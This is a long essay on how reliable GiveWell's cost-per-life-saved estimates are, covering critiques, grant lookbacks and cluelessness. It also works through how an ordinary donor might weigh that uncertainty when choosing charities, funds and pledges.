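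Noah Haber, who won a GiveWell contest for criticism, argued that this was not enough protection against the optimizer's curse. He wanted GiveWell to rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as one that each has an 80% chance of beating. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) answers that this would penalize weak evidence twice. That is right if GiveWell's staff have already adjusted every part of the calculation properly, but they found cases where they had not. They had assumed that mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide made nets 59% less effective in Chad but only 14% less in neighbouring Nigeria. The difference probably reflected unreliable tests, and may have led GiveWell to give too little to Chad.

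GiveWell decided to keep ranking programmes by its best guesses but to publish more about how wrong they might be. Its researchers now estimate a 25th and a 75th percentile for important inputs, meaning that they see a one-in-four chance that the true value is below the first and the same chance that it is above the second. For some programmes, they then run simulations that draw a value for each input thousands of times to show how much the result varies. GiveWell's best guess was that nets in Uganda were 18 times as good as its cash benchmark, with a range of 7 to 27.

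The latest range is for a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) gives a best guess of 16 times the benchmark, with a range of 5.4 to 20.8. If the number of deaths averted is proportional to these multiples, the best guess of $4,100 per life has a range of about $3,200 to $12,000. This range covers only the middle half of the possibilities, and there is more than a one-in-four chance that the grant falls below GiveWell's own minimum of 6 times the benchmark.

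A simulation covers only the uncertainty that people put into it. If the researchers have left out an important benefit or harm, both the best guess and the range will be wrong.

### What happened to past grants

GiveWell began publishing formal reviews of its past grants in 2025. For three of the four grants in this table, the results were far from the forecast.

| Grant | Forecast | Later finding |
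|---|---|---|
| Cash incentives for vaccination in Nigeria, $17 million | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 deaths averted |
| Vitamin A in Nigeria, first $5.5 million | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 deaths averted |
| Chlorine dispensers in East Africa and Malawi, about $65 million | About 5 million users | About 2 million users |
| Bednets in Congo, 2023 | – | About as good as forecast |

Dividing the money by the deaths averted gives a rough cost per life. For the vaccination grant, it fell from about $4,000 to $2,200, mainly because enrolling a child cost $20 instead of $40. For vitamin A, it rose from $2,500 to $12,200. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* attributes the increase to new data showing that fewer Nigerian children lacked vitamin A than staff had thought, and that more of them would have received it anyway.

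Evidence Action, the charity that runs the chlorine dispensers, had its own staff measure their use. The staff tested household water by matching its colour to a wheel, which takes some judgement. A separate study in Kenya then found much lower use. GiveWell's *Lookback*, from September 2025, cut the grant's estimated value from 7 times the benchmark to 5. The new figure assumed that the charity had overestimated use by less in Uganda and Malawi than in Kenya. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* reports that independent surveyors found far worse results in those two countries than GiveWell had assumed. GiveWell did not renew the grant, and Evidence Action is ending the programme in Malawi and shrinking it in Uganda.

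The vaccination and vitamin A grants averted about 8,350 deaths, more than the 6,500 GiveWell had forecast. GiveWell had also expected the dispensers to avert about 9,000 deaths. If that number fell as much as the number of users, to 3,600, the three grants together averted about 12,000 deaths instead of 15,500. The optimizer's curse would lead us to expect a shortfall like this one of 23%, though three grants are too few to prove it. The result also suggests that a donor can rely more on an average over many grants than on the figure for any one of them.

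The reviews have their own weaknesses. GiveWell chose which grants to review, and for the first two it mostly compared an old calculation with a newer one, since nobody had counted the deaths. Twelve days after publishing those two reviews, GiveWell found a mistake that had roughly halved its estimate of the deaths averted by vaccination incentives. At GiveWell's June 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*, Alex Cohen, a programme director, warned colleagues against treating a result like "8x" as precise when it has "huge error bands around it".

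GiveWell tried to measure directly how nets affected deaths in Congo. Net campaigns reach different provinces at different times, so GiveWell used a national survey to compare children born just before and just after a campaign. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that mortality was 16% lower among those born in the year after, while GiveWell's model had implied a fall of at most about 14%. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about a third to a slight rise, so the survey alone can't show that the nets worked. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* adds that an independent researcher has repeated the analysis and that GiveWell is still reviewing the results.

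### Could a life really cost $20,000?

Some outsiders think the true cost of saving a life with nets is much higher. One critic worked through GiveWell's 2021 calculation for Congo in a series of posts on the effective altruism forum. *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading—Part 2* notes that the cost there was $7,426 per life, well above the usual figures. *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading—Part 3* argues that the true cost is so uncertain that it "could be $20,000 or more".

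GiveWell expected that protecting 1,000 young children for a year would save 2.72 of them. The calculation assumed that nets prevent 17% of child deaths, which implies that about 16 of the 1,000 would die each year without them. GiveWell later estimated that 8.4% of Congolese children die before they turn five, or about 17 per 1,000 each year. The three sources it averaged range from 6.8% to 9.3%. Using the lowest would raise the cost per life by about a quarter, which would still leave it far below $20,000.

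Saving a life would cost $20,000 if the nets prevented only 37% as many deaths as GiveWell calculated. In the survey of Congolese children, mortality would then have fallen by about 5% after a campaign, which is within the survey's margin of error. The critic's figure is therefore possible, and it widens the range of possible costs. But the critic hasn't shown that it is likely. The survey's best estimate is a 14% fall, and randomized trials in several countries have also found that nets save lives.

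The Happier Lives Institute, which judges charities by how much they improve people's happiness, made a more specific criticism in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers*. It changed several of GiveWell's assumptions at once and found that the estimated effect of nets fell by 29%. If its changes are right, the same amount of good costs about 41% more. That increase is much smaller than the width of GiveWell's own range.

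### If lives are so cheap, why has nobody saved them?

Ben Hoffman, who used to work at GiveWell, thinks the figures can't be right because rich foundations would already have paid to save the lives. In a 2019 essay, *Drowning Children Are Rare*, he noted that about ten million people a year died from infections, poor nutrition and complications of pregnancy and birth. Even if each death cost $5,000 to prevent, preventing them all would cost $50 billion, about as much as the Gates Foundation alone could have paid. He concluded that either the big foundations were hoarding money while millions died or the figures were wildly exaggerated. He also noted that GiveWell had advised its largest funder, Good Ventures, not to give its top charities all the money they could use.

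The $50 billion is the cost for one year, so the Gates Foundation would have had nothing left for the next. Hoffman expected this objection and replied that wiping out infectious diseases would bring lasting gains. But nets don't wipe out malaria, and in Congo about half of them wear out within 18 months. Most of the ten million deaths would also cost far more than $5,000 to prevent.

Hoffman's puzzle is harder to dismiss when applied to malaria alone. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and at $5,000 per death prevented, preventing them all would cost $3 billion a year. Governments and foundations could afford that.

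Cheap ways to save lives can go unfunded for years, because a foundation that pays for nets makes no money from them and the families who need them can't afford to pay. His argument seems to treat these opportunities like underpriced shares, which investors buy quickly because they can profit. The reasons for these funding gaps are often mundane. For example, the Global Fund, the world's largest funder of malaria programmes, gives no country more than 10% of its malaria money, although about 11% of all malaria deaths are in Congo and other donors don't make up the difference. GiveWell estimates that without its grant, 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no net campaign between 2027 and 2029.

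The first half of Hoffman's dilemma may also be true. Foundations do hold money back, sometimes because they expect to find something better. Coefficient Giving set its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations at the point where it expected another dollar to do about as much good there as in its other work. It may be wrong about how much good its other work does, but its choice doesn't imply that it disbelieves GiveWell's figures.

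Hoffman is right that only a limited number of lives can be saved cheaply, which is why GiveWell lowered its minimum cost-effectiveness when it came to expect more money. His argument gives donors a reason to ask why a funding gap exists, and to trust a cost-per-life figure less if nobody can explain the gap. But it doesn't identify a mistake in the calculation or establish the correct figure.

### Harms that the figure leaves out

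A cost-per-life figure can be accurate about deaths averted and still leave out harm. In his 2024 Wired essay *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, Leif Wenar accuses GiveWell of advertising the lives its charities save without telling donors about the people those charities may hurt. For example, some families use bednets for fishing, which can damage fish stocks.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that harms matter but don't by themselves show that giving is wrong, since we have to weigh them against the benefits. Most people accept this about vaccines, which occasionally injure someone. If a programme prevented 100 deaths for every two it caused, subtracting those two would raise the cost per life saved from $4,100 to about $4,180. The cost would double if the programme caused 50 deaths for every 100 it prevented.

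This answers the claim that any harm is too much, but Wenar can still object that the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit, and that nobody asked them. He is also right that donors should hear about the harms. GiveWell looks for some of them. When it sent surveyors to five Congolese provinces, people described fraud, favouritism and nets used in log rafts. Its calculation for Uganda adjusts for a programme's other benefits and downsides, which on balance raises the estimate by 38%.

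The survey of Congolese children is also somewhat reassuring, because it counted deaths from every cause. If the nets had killed many young children in some unexpected way, mortality would have fallen less. But the survey could not detect harm to adults, or harm that appears only decades later.

The philosopher Larry Temkin worries most about this slower kind of harm. He gave to aid organisations for decades and taught Singer's arguments, but in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022) he draws on the economist Angus Deaton to argue that aid can weaken governments, because a government that depends on foreign money has less reason to listen to its citizens. Charities also hire capable local doctors and officials who might otherwise have run public services. After the Rwandan genocide, aid to refugee camps in what is now Congo helped feed and strengthen the killers who controlled them. Temkin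 adds that each gift could do good by itself while all the gifts together did harm, much as thousands of cars cause a traffic jam even though each one hardly affects traffic.

GiveWell's experience gives his worry some support. The vitamin A charity entered two Nigerian states and left soon after, when new estimates made its work there look less worthwhile. GiveWell thinks the quick exits may have strained relations with the state governments and contributed to a later fall in the number of children getting the supplements. It also expects to pay for about two-thirds of Congo's next round of nets, and acknowledges that this could lead other funders to do less.

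Nobody knows how large these political effects are. They are more plausible for money given to governments, or for aid to camps that armed men control, than for nets given directly to households. Some aid may also strengthen governments. GiveWell paid for advisers who helped Tanzania's health ministry forecast how much of a pneumonia drug it needed, and the share of clinics with the drug in stock rose from about half to 90%. So Temkin's argument widens the range of effects a donation might have and makes the worst of them worse. It would change the best guess much only if someone showed that a particular programme was weakening a government enough to cause many deaths.

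### Cluelessness

Even a complete list of a gift's harms and benefits over the next 50 years would leave out most of its effects. A child who survives malaria may have children and grandchildren, and each of them will affect other people. Cluelessness means having no usable view of an action's total long-run effects.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman described a bandit who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, in what is now southern Germany, about 100 years before the birth of Jesus. The woman was a distant ancestor of Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and we can't foresee the distant effects of our acts either. Even small acts change when people meet and conceive children, and so change who will exist centuries from now. Lenman argued that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we hardly ever have any idea whether we have acted rightly.

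In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that we can't foresee the long-run effects of saving a life but denies that they always matter to a decision. We have no more reason to think that saving a particular child will lead to a future tyrant than to think it will prevent one. Suppose a $4,100 gift prevents one death now and is equally likely to cause or prevent 1,000 deaths later. The possible outcomes vary enormously, but the gift still prevents one death on average, so it is still worth making.

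Greaves thinks some effects don't cancel out like this, because we have specific reasons to expect effects in opposite directions but can't tell which reasons are stronger. Saving many children's lives may make a country's population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population could make people poorer by using up scarce land, or richer by producing more workers and ideas. Reasonable people could weigh these effects very differently. Suppose a gift saves one life directly, and the evidence is consistent with an average later effect anywhere between ten deaths caused and ten prevented. The gift's total effect is then between nine deaths caused and 11 prevented, so a donor who looks only at total consequences can't say whether it does more good than harm.

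GiveWell's calculations avoid the problem by leaving out distant effects. For instance, they count higher incomes for only 40 years. This is a sensible way to compare two malaria charities, whose later effects are probably similar, but it can't show that either makes the future better overall.

More data on nets would not remove this doubt, because it isn't about the price of saving a life. If cluelessness prevents us from judging a gift by its total consequences, it also prevents us from judging every alternative that way, including keeping the money, spending it on a holiday or giving it to an opera house, since each of these would also change who exists in the future. Some longtermists hope to avoid cluelessness by choosing acts with large and predictable effects on the distant future, such as preventing human extinction. But they need to know that their efforts will make extinction less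 likely and that a longer human future will be good, and there are specific reasons to doubt both.

Lenman thought his argument counted against consequentialism, not against helping people, because we plainly have reasons to act that don't depend on what happens in a thousand years. A passer-by who pulls a child out of a pond has such a reason, although she has no idea who his descendants will be. Singer's premise that we ought to prevent something very bad when we can do so with little sacrifice doesn't require her to know who they will be.

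## How an ordinary donor can decide

The woman who earns $60,000 a year can accept that she has a reason to help strangers and still not know whether to give away $6,000, or where to send it. She starts from a cost of $4,500 per life saved, near the middle of the figures for GiveWell's top charities. At that cost, her gift would prevent 1.3 deaths on average, but she has read that the true cost could be much higher.

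| True cost per life | Average deaths averted by $6,000 | Chance of averting at least one | Average deaths averted over 30 years of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,500 | 1.3 | 74% | 40 |
| $13,500 (three times the estimate) | 0.44 | 36% | 13 |
| $45,000 (ten times the estimate) | 0.13 | 12% | 4 |

She can weight the rows by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that $4,500 is right, a 30% chance that the true cost is three times as high, and a 20% chance that it is ten times as high. Her gift then averts 0.5 × 1.33 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.13, or about 0.83 deaths on average, at roughly $7,300 per life. She has to average the deaths averted rather than the costs, because the weighted average cost of $15,300 would make her gift look less than half as good as it is.

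### How wrong the figure would have to be

Whether averting 0.83 deaths is worth $6,000 depends on what she would otherwise do with the money. She can work out how many times too low the estimate would have to be before her best alternative did just as much good:

break-even error = cost of doing as much good another way / $4,500

Suppose she would otherwise give the money as cash to very poor families. By GiveWell's moral weights, it takes about $42,000 in cash to do as much good as saving a young child's life, so she should still choose the health charity unless its true cost per life is more than about nine times the estimate.

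The value of cash is uncertain too. GiveWell's benchmark counts only what the recipients can buy. If cash did three times as much good as that, the break-even error would fall to about 3. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* lists a $4.6 million grant to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, to test versions of its programme that might do at least 6 times as much good as the benchmark.

If she doesn't give the money away, she will most likely spend it on herself. GiveWell's weights assign one point to doubling a person's consumption for a year and 127 points to saving a young child's life, so her gift would do about 169 points of good. Halving an income takes between six and seven cuts of 10%, each applied to what remains. If halving her income matters as much to her as it would to a poor person, she loses about 0.15 points from one such cut. The estimate would therefore have to be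 about 1,100 times too low for keeping the money to do as much good.

That number falls to about 280 if three other people live on her income, because all four lose. If she lives alone but counts her own welfare 100 times as heavily as a stranger's, it falls to 11.

For a hospital at home, she can estimate a rough price per life. Founders Pledge's *Why saving lives is more complicated than you'd think* reports that Britain's National Health Service considers £20,000–30,000 a reasonable price for one year of healthy life. If saving a life means adding 30 healthy years, the lower figure gives £600,000 per life, or about $780,000 at $1.30 to the pound.

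| What she would do otherwise | Cost of doing as much good as saving one young child | How many times too low $4,500 would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Spend the money on herself, living alone | About $5 million | 1,100 |
| Pay for health care at the British price | About $780,000 | 170 |
| Give cash to very poor families | $42,000 | 9 |
| Buy bednets at GiveWell's average | $5,500 | 1.2 |

So even very large errors wouldn't change her decision to give the money away instead of spending it on herself, but a small one could change which health charity she should choose. Choosing the wrong one makes only a small difference. If she buys bednets when another charity could have saved lives for $4,500 each, she averts 1.1 deaths instead of 1.3.

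Some errors don't affect a donor's choice between two charities. If GiveWell counts too many indirect deaths from malaria, bed nets and malaria medicine will both look better than they are, by similar amounts. The error matters only if she is comparing either of them with something else, such as vaccination.

A donor who distrusts moral weights can ask herself how much she would pay at most to save one stranger. If her answer is $45,000, the estimated cost of saving a life could be ten times too low and she would still want to give. If it is $6,000, a true cost more than a third above the estimate would change her mind. This test compares amounts of good and leaves out what she owes, so she may still decide that she is entitled to keep the money however much good it would do.

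The break-even test also assumes that the gift does some good. If a programme killed more people than it saved, even the weakest alternative would be better, so the donor should look for evidence of serious harm before calculating the ratio of costs.

### What a best estimate tells a reader

Chappell (2024), in *Good Judgment with Numbers*, argues that people should neither follow a calculation blindly nor dismiss numbers altogether. In an online discussion, he defended charity evaluators against a critic who said they make their figures sound more certain than they are. The critic quoted a statement that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for $5,500 on average. He or she complained that readers couldn't tell whether GiveWell was nearly certain of a figure between $5,000 and $6,000 or thought it could be anywhere from $2,000 to $9,000, and that people then repeated the number as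 objective fact.

Chappell replied that a best estimate is not a claim of certainty, and that readers who take it as one are responsible for that mistake. He argued that casual readers need the number relevant to their decision and can look up the rest. He compared this to public health experts who recommend vaccines in simple terms without listing every qualification.

Another participant took a position in between. If a mechanic estimates $1,000 for a repair, the customer should understand that the bill might be $1,200, but she could fairly be upset by a bill for $2,000, even if $1,000 had been the mechanic's best estimate. This participant thought readers had enough warning about GiveWell's figure because it was rounded, presented as an estimate and linked to a fuller explanation, but that a range from $500 to $50,000 would have called for more warning.

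GiveWell's figures are less precise than the mechanic's. Its range for the large grant for nets in Congo implies a one-in-four chance that saving a life costs more than $12,000, against a best guess of $4,100. For a $1,000 repair, that would be a one-in-four chance of a bill above $2,900. Chappell is right about what the words mean, but a charity that knows how readers interpret them can easily add the range. Otherwise, readers who took $4,500 as a price may feel cheated when they learn more, and stop giving.

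"Best estimate" could also mean either the most likely result or the average. Someone in the same discussion gave the example of a project with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The most likely number of lives saved is zero, but the average is ten, and a donor comparing projects needs the average. Chappell didn't know which GiveWell meant, though he doubted that the two differed much for charities as well tested as these.

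The range matters to the woman with $6,000 only if it could change what she does. She can ignore it when choosing between a malaria charity and a holiday. But if someone tells her that keeping $4,500 makes her responsible for a child's death, she can fairly answer that nobody knows the cost of saving a life that exactly.

### What she can check and what she has to trust

GiveWell publishes its calculations, so in principle she could check them herself. Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao spent about 300 hours building uncertainty into GiveWell's models for a contest GiveWell held to invite criticism. At her wage of about $30 an hour, that time would be worth about $9,000, more than she is giving. GiveWell's researchers work over 100,000 hours a year.

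A single evening of reading is easier to justify. Suppose three hours give her a 10% chance of finding a charity that does 50% more good. On average, that is worth as much as giving another $300, for $90 of her time. In a 2023 study, three scholars of nonprofit management asked nearly 2,000 US adults to choose among ten hypothetical charities. A Nonprofit Quarterly article by one of them, *Outsourcing cost of impact data could mean 13 percent more bang*, estimates that donations could do about $7 billion more good if donors didn't have to pay for impact data themselves.

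A donor can find out in an evening how much independent evidence supports a recommendation. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) cites many good studies of nets and malaria medicine. For cash incentives for vaccination, it cites one high-quality study of the charity's own programme. It also notes that the results for vitamin A vary between studies. The donor doesn't need statistics to see that a single study is easier to overturn than many that agree.

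She should also ask who paid for the research. Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) report in *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* that GiveWell spends around $10 million a year on new randomized trials, and that some of these trials have affected tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars in later grants. An evaluator that pays for research could be tempted to hide disappointing results. The best evidence that GiveWell resists this temptation is that it has published some disappointing results, such as the surveys that led it to stop funding chlorine dispensers.

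A donor can also easily check an evaluator's record of corrections. If an evaluator has never published one, probably nobody has looked hard enough for errors. The Happier Lives Institute criticised GiveWell's estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness, and *Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact* (Sempere, 2022) quotes GiveWell's reply that it expected to cut the estimate by 10–30%. A 30% cut means the same good costs 43% more. That could move deworming down a list of charities, but it is far smaller than most of the errors in the break-even table.

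Conflicts of interest are a little harder to check. GiveWell takes no fee from gifts to its top charities, but donors paid for its $23 million of operating costs in 2025, so it has a reason to make giving look worthwhile. It limits any one donor to 20% of those costs. But of the $496 million that people gave through GiveWell that year, $360 million came from 39 donors who each gave at least $1 million. The 9,703 people who gave between $1,000 and $9,999, as she would, provided about 5%.

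The donor has to take much of the calculation on trust. She can't check how likely another funder was to pay for the nets, how much staff should discount a surprising trial result, or whether a charity's field workers filled in their forms honestly. GiveWell admits that it doesn't know whether its adjustments for the optimizer's curse are correct. It is reasonable to rely on an evaluator when outsiders can inspect its work and have prompted changes to it, much as patients rely on doctors whom other doctors can correct.

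A donor doesn't have to defer to GiveWell's staff about values, because being good at estimating malaria deaths doesn't make them experts on whether correcting clubfoot in five children matters more than saving one child's life. If she disagrees with their moral weights, she can accept their facts and still choose a different charity.

A donor should check much harder if someone recommends a charity that seems ten times better than anything similar. The charity may really be that good, but unusually high estimates are more likely to be too high, so she has reason to suspect an error first, especially if the evaluator's friends run the charity or no outsider has examined the figures.

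### What donors believe about charities

Most people underestimate how much charities differ in effectiveness. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020) asked 168 Americans to compare the most cost-effective charity helping the world's poorest people with an average one. Depending on how the question was asked, the median answer was that the best charity was 1.5, 1.6 or 2 times as effective. Two hundred people on the University of Oxford's campus also gave a median of 2. The median was 50 among 861 effective altruists and 100 among 45 experts in fields such as health economics.

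The experts were giving opinions, not measurements. The researchers had recruited 78 people, partly by asking experts to suggest others, and 33 of them dropped out or said they weren't experts. But only a quarter of the experts said 14 or less, while three-quarters of the Americans and the Oxford group said 4 or less. If the woman already gives to an average charity for the world's poorest, the $4,500 figure would have to be 100 times too low to remove her reason to switch, based on the experts' median answer, or 14 times too low based on the more cautious one.

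The same Americans thought the best charity could save a life for $100 and an average one for $150. GiveWell's figure was then about $2,000. People who believe this are likely to find the truth discouraging. A working musician who later wrote the Founders Pledge article was disappointed to learn that giving away 10% of their income would save about one life a year, rather than tens or thousands.

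Correcting the belief changed some people's choices. The researchers asked 423 other Americans either to give an imaginary $100 to the best charity or to give it $60 and an average charity $40. Among people who heard that the best charity was 1.5 times as effective, 38% gave it everything, about the same share as among those who heard no figure. Among people who heard that it was 100 times as effective, 56% gave it everything, and the other 44% still split the money.

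People may behave differently with real money. Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood tested this with Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that combines small loans with business training and health services. In 2007 and 2008 the charity sent fundraising letters to 21,643 people who had all given at least once in the previous three years. Some letters included a page telling a personal story about a woman in the programme. Others had the same page, but with a last paragraph explaining that researchers had rigorously tested the programme and found that it helped women run their businesses better. The second round of letters named researchers connected with Yale.

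In a fundraising experiment, sending people evidence that a programme worked made no difference on average to how many gave or how much. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* reports opposite effects on two groups. With the evidence, people who had previously given $100 or more gave $12.98 more than the average of $92.17 without it. Among people who had given less than $100, the evidence lowered the share who gave by 1.4 percentage points, from 27.5%. Karlan and Wood (2017), in *The Effect of Effectiveness*, suggest that the larger donors wanted results, while the smaller ones gave for the pleasure of giving, which analysis spoiled. That fits the figures, but the experiment didn't measure motives. The letters also told people only that the programme worked, not that it did more good per dollar than others.

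Newer studies are also mixed. *What works to increase charitable donations?*, a review of 21 earlier reviews covering 1,339 studies, finds that the average fundraising technique has only a small effect (a correlation of 0.08). Describing a donation's impact is among the four techniques with the best support. *Pilot study results* tests an approach its author had been using to interest people in effective altruism, which was to tell them how widely charities differ. This raised neither their interest nor their donations to effective charities.

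*Impacts of Effective Altruism on Donor Behaviour* (Berge, Berge and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which researchers told some participants about effective altruism and then recorded which organisations they supported. The researchers found no effect on donations to advocacy groups, although critics often say that the movement draws people away from politics. According to the experiment's registry entry, *Donor behaviour towards non-governmental organizations*, the information increased support for organisations that work internationally, mainly among people who had trusted charities less and cared less about treating everyone alike.

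Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated some older experiments with 1,403 Americans and found several habits that donors can look for in themselves. In one experiment, two charities each prevented five deaths for every $1,000, but the first spent $200 of that on advertising and the second spent $100. Participants gave about three-quarters of the money to the second. The cost per life saved already includes advertising and salaries, so a donor who also penalizes a charity for those expenses counts them twice.

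Participants gave about 70% of the money to a charity with a better past record, even when the researchers told them that the two charities would do equally well with the next dollar. When children at home and abroad were equally needy, participants gave a little over 60% to the children at home.

### One charity or several

In another of Chan and Feldman's questions, one charity could save a life for $10,000 and the other for $12,500, and both helped the same groups of people with the same problems. On average, participants gave 19% of the money to the $12,500 charity. An investor has a good reason to spread her money, because losing everything would hurt her more than doubling it would help. That reason doesn't apply to a donor, since the second life she saves matters as much as the first. And $6,000 is too little to use up the best charity's opportunities.

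Splitting a donation sacrifices little good when the charities are similarly effective. If the woman divided her $6,000 as Chan and Feldman's participants did, she would lose less than 4% of the good she could have done. If she sent 40% of the money to a charity 100 times less effective than the best, she would lose almost 40%.

A donor who really can't tell which of two charities is better loses nothing, on average, by giving to both. Scott Alexander writes in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* that people tell him they spent ten hours at a spreadsheet trying to choose between a malaria charity and one working on existential risk. They found so many considerations that they gave up and donated to both.

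Splitting can also help someone who is attached to a less effective charity. The psychologists Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene asked people to choose between their favourite charity and one that experts recommended, and gave them evidence that the second was more cost-effective. According to Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023), 82% stayed with their favourite. People gave more effectively when they could keep supporting their favourite and received larger matching funds for choosing more cost-effective charities. A website that Caviola and Greene built on this idea raised more than $1.5 million in its first 14 months. If the woman would otherwise give everything to her local animal shelter, giving half to a malaria charity is a large improvement, even if giving all of it would be better.

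### A managed fund or a named charity

A donor who chooses a charity by name knows where her money goes, but giving to a fund lets its staff send the money wherever they see the largest funding gap when they spend it. Most people who give through GiveWell prefer to leave the choice to its staff, and about 95% of the money it raised in 2025 was not restricted to one charity.

GiveWell's Top Charities Fund supports only the four programmes on its list. GiveWell commits each gift within six months, then emails the donor with the programmes it chose and what it expects the money to achieve. The All Grants Fund can pay for anything that meets GiveWell's minimum, including new programmes and research. GiveWell is less sure of these grants individually, but believes together they do the most good.

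A donor should look at what a fund pays for before choosing it. GiveWell's grants in 2025 included $6.3 million for family planning and $6.5 million for work on bridges in Uganda and Rwanda. Someone who objects to contraception, or who wants her money to go only to programmes with a long record, can choose the Top Charities Fund. GiveWell also has an Unrestricted Fund, which can pay for GiveWell's staff and offices as well as grants.

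A donor who names a charity has less control than she might expect, because GiveWell may respond by giving that charity less. Donating to a GiveWell fund is simpler if she shares GiveWell's values and doesn't want to follow its research. Naming a charity makes more sense if she has a reason to disagree with GiveWell, for instance because she thinks preventing a newborn's death matters as much as preventing a five-year-old's.

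### A pledge or a yearly decision

Alexander admits he probably wouldn't give much if he hadn't taken Giving What We Can's pledge to donate 10% of his income. He writes that it never feels like the right time and that he always needs the money for something else. When he receives unexpected money, he sometimes donates it and plans to make his usual year-end donation as well, but then uses having already met his pledge as an excuse to skip it.

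The same thing happens with his research. Each year he plans to find promising charities that others have overlooked, and each 27 December he realises that he hasn't started. He then usually gives to whichever charity GiveWell ranks first.

One man's account can't show how much pledges change giving, and people who take them probably want to give more than most people do. But he may not be unusual. In *Research on nudging people to increase donations*, a commenter who works on surveys of effective altruists reports that members may plan to give more than they actually do, depending on how the data are read.

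If the woman decided each year whether to give, and did so in seven years out of ten, she would give $126,000 over 30 years instead of $180,000. At $4,500 per life saved, her donations would avert 28 deaths instead of 40.

A pledge can also bind her when it shouldn't, such as when she loses her job or has to support a sick parent. A percentage pledge adjusts to a lower income but not to higher costs, so she could write down in advance what would excuse her. She could also pledge for three years at a time and then decide whether to renew. Since Alexander's trouble came partly from windfalls, she would do well to decide beforehand whether an inheritance counts as income.

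A donor can commit to giving 10% of her income and still change charities whenever the evidence changes. The fixed amount helps because she is likely to make excuses for giving less. She can stay flexible about where the money goes, since the experts are likely to be wrong about that.

### Giving without joining

She can do all of this without becoming an effective altruist. Giving What We Can's *Outreach/education related to effective giving or effective altruism* notes that people can give effectively without considering themselves effective altruists, and that some effective altruists focus on their careers instead of giving. Alexander thinks Bill Gates follows the movement's philosophy but doesn't belong to its social circle.

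A donor also doesn't have to accept the movement's other conclusions. GiveWell's calculation for malaria medicine uses death rates, prices and guesses about other funders, so the result would be the same even if AI posed no danger and shrimp couldn't feel anything. She does have to believe that a foreign child's life matters a good deal and that she can reasonably compare charities, but many people who have never heard of effective altruism believe both.

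She would miss the encouragement that members give one another, but Alexander points out that religions and political groups have their own ways of encouraging people to do good. She could make her promise to her church or her husband, or just ask her bank to send $500 to a malaria charity every payday.
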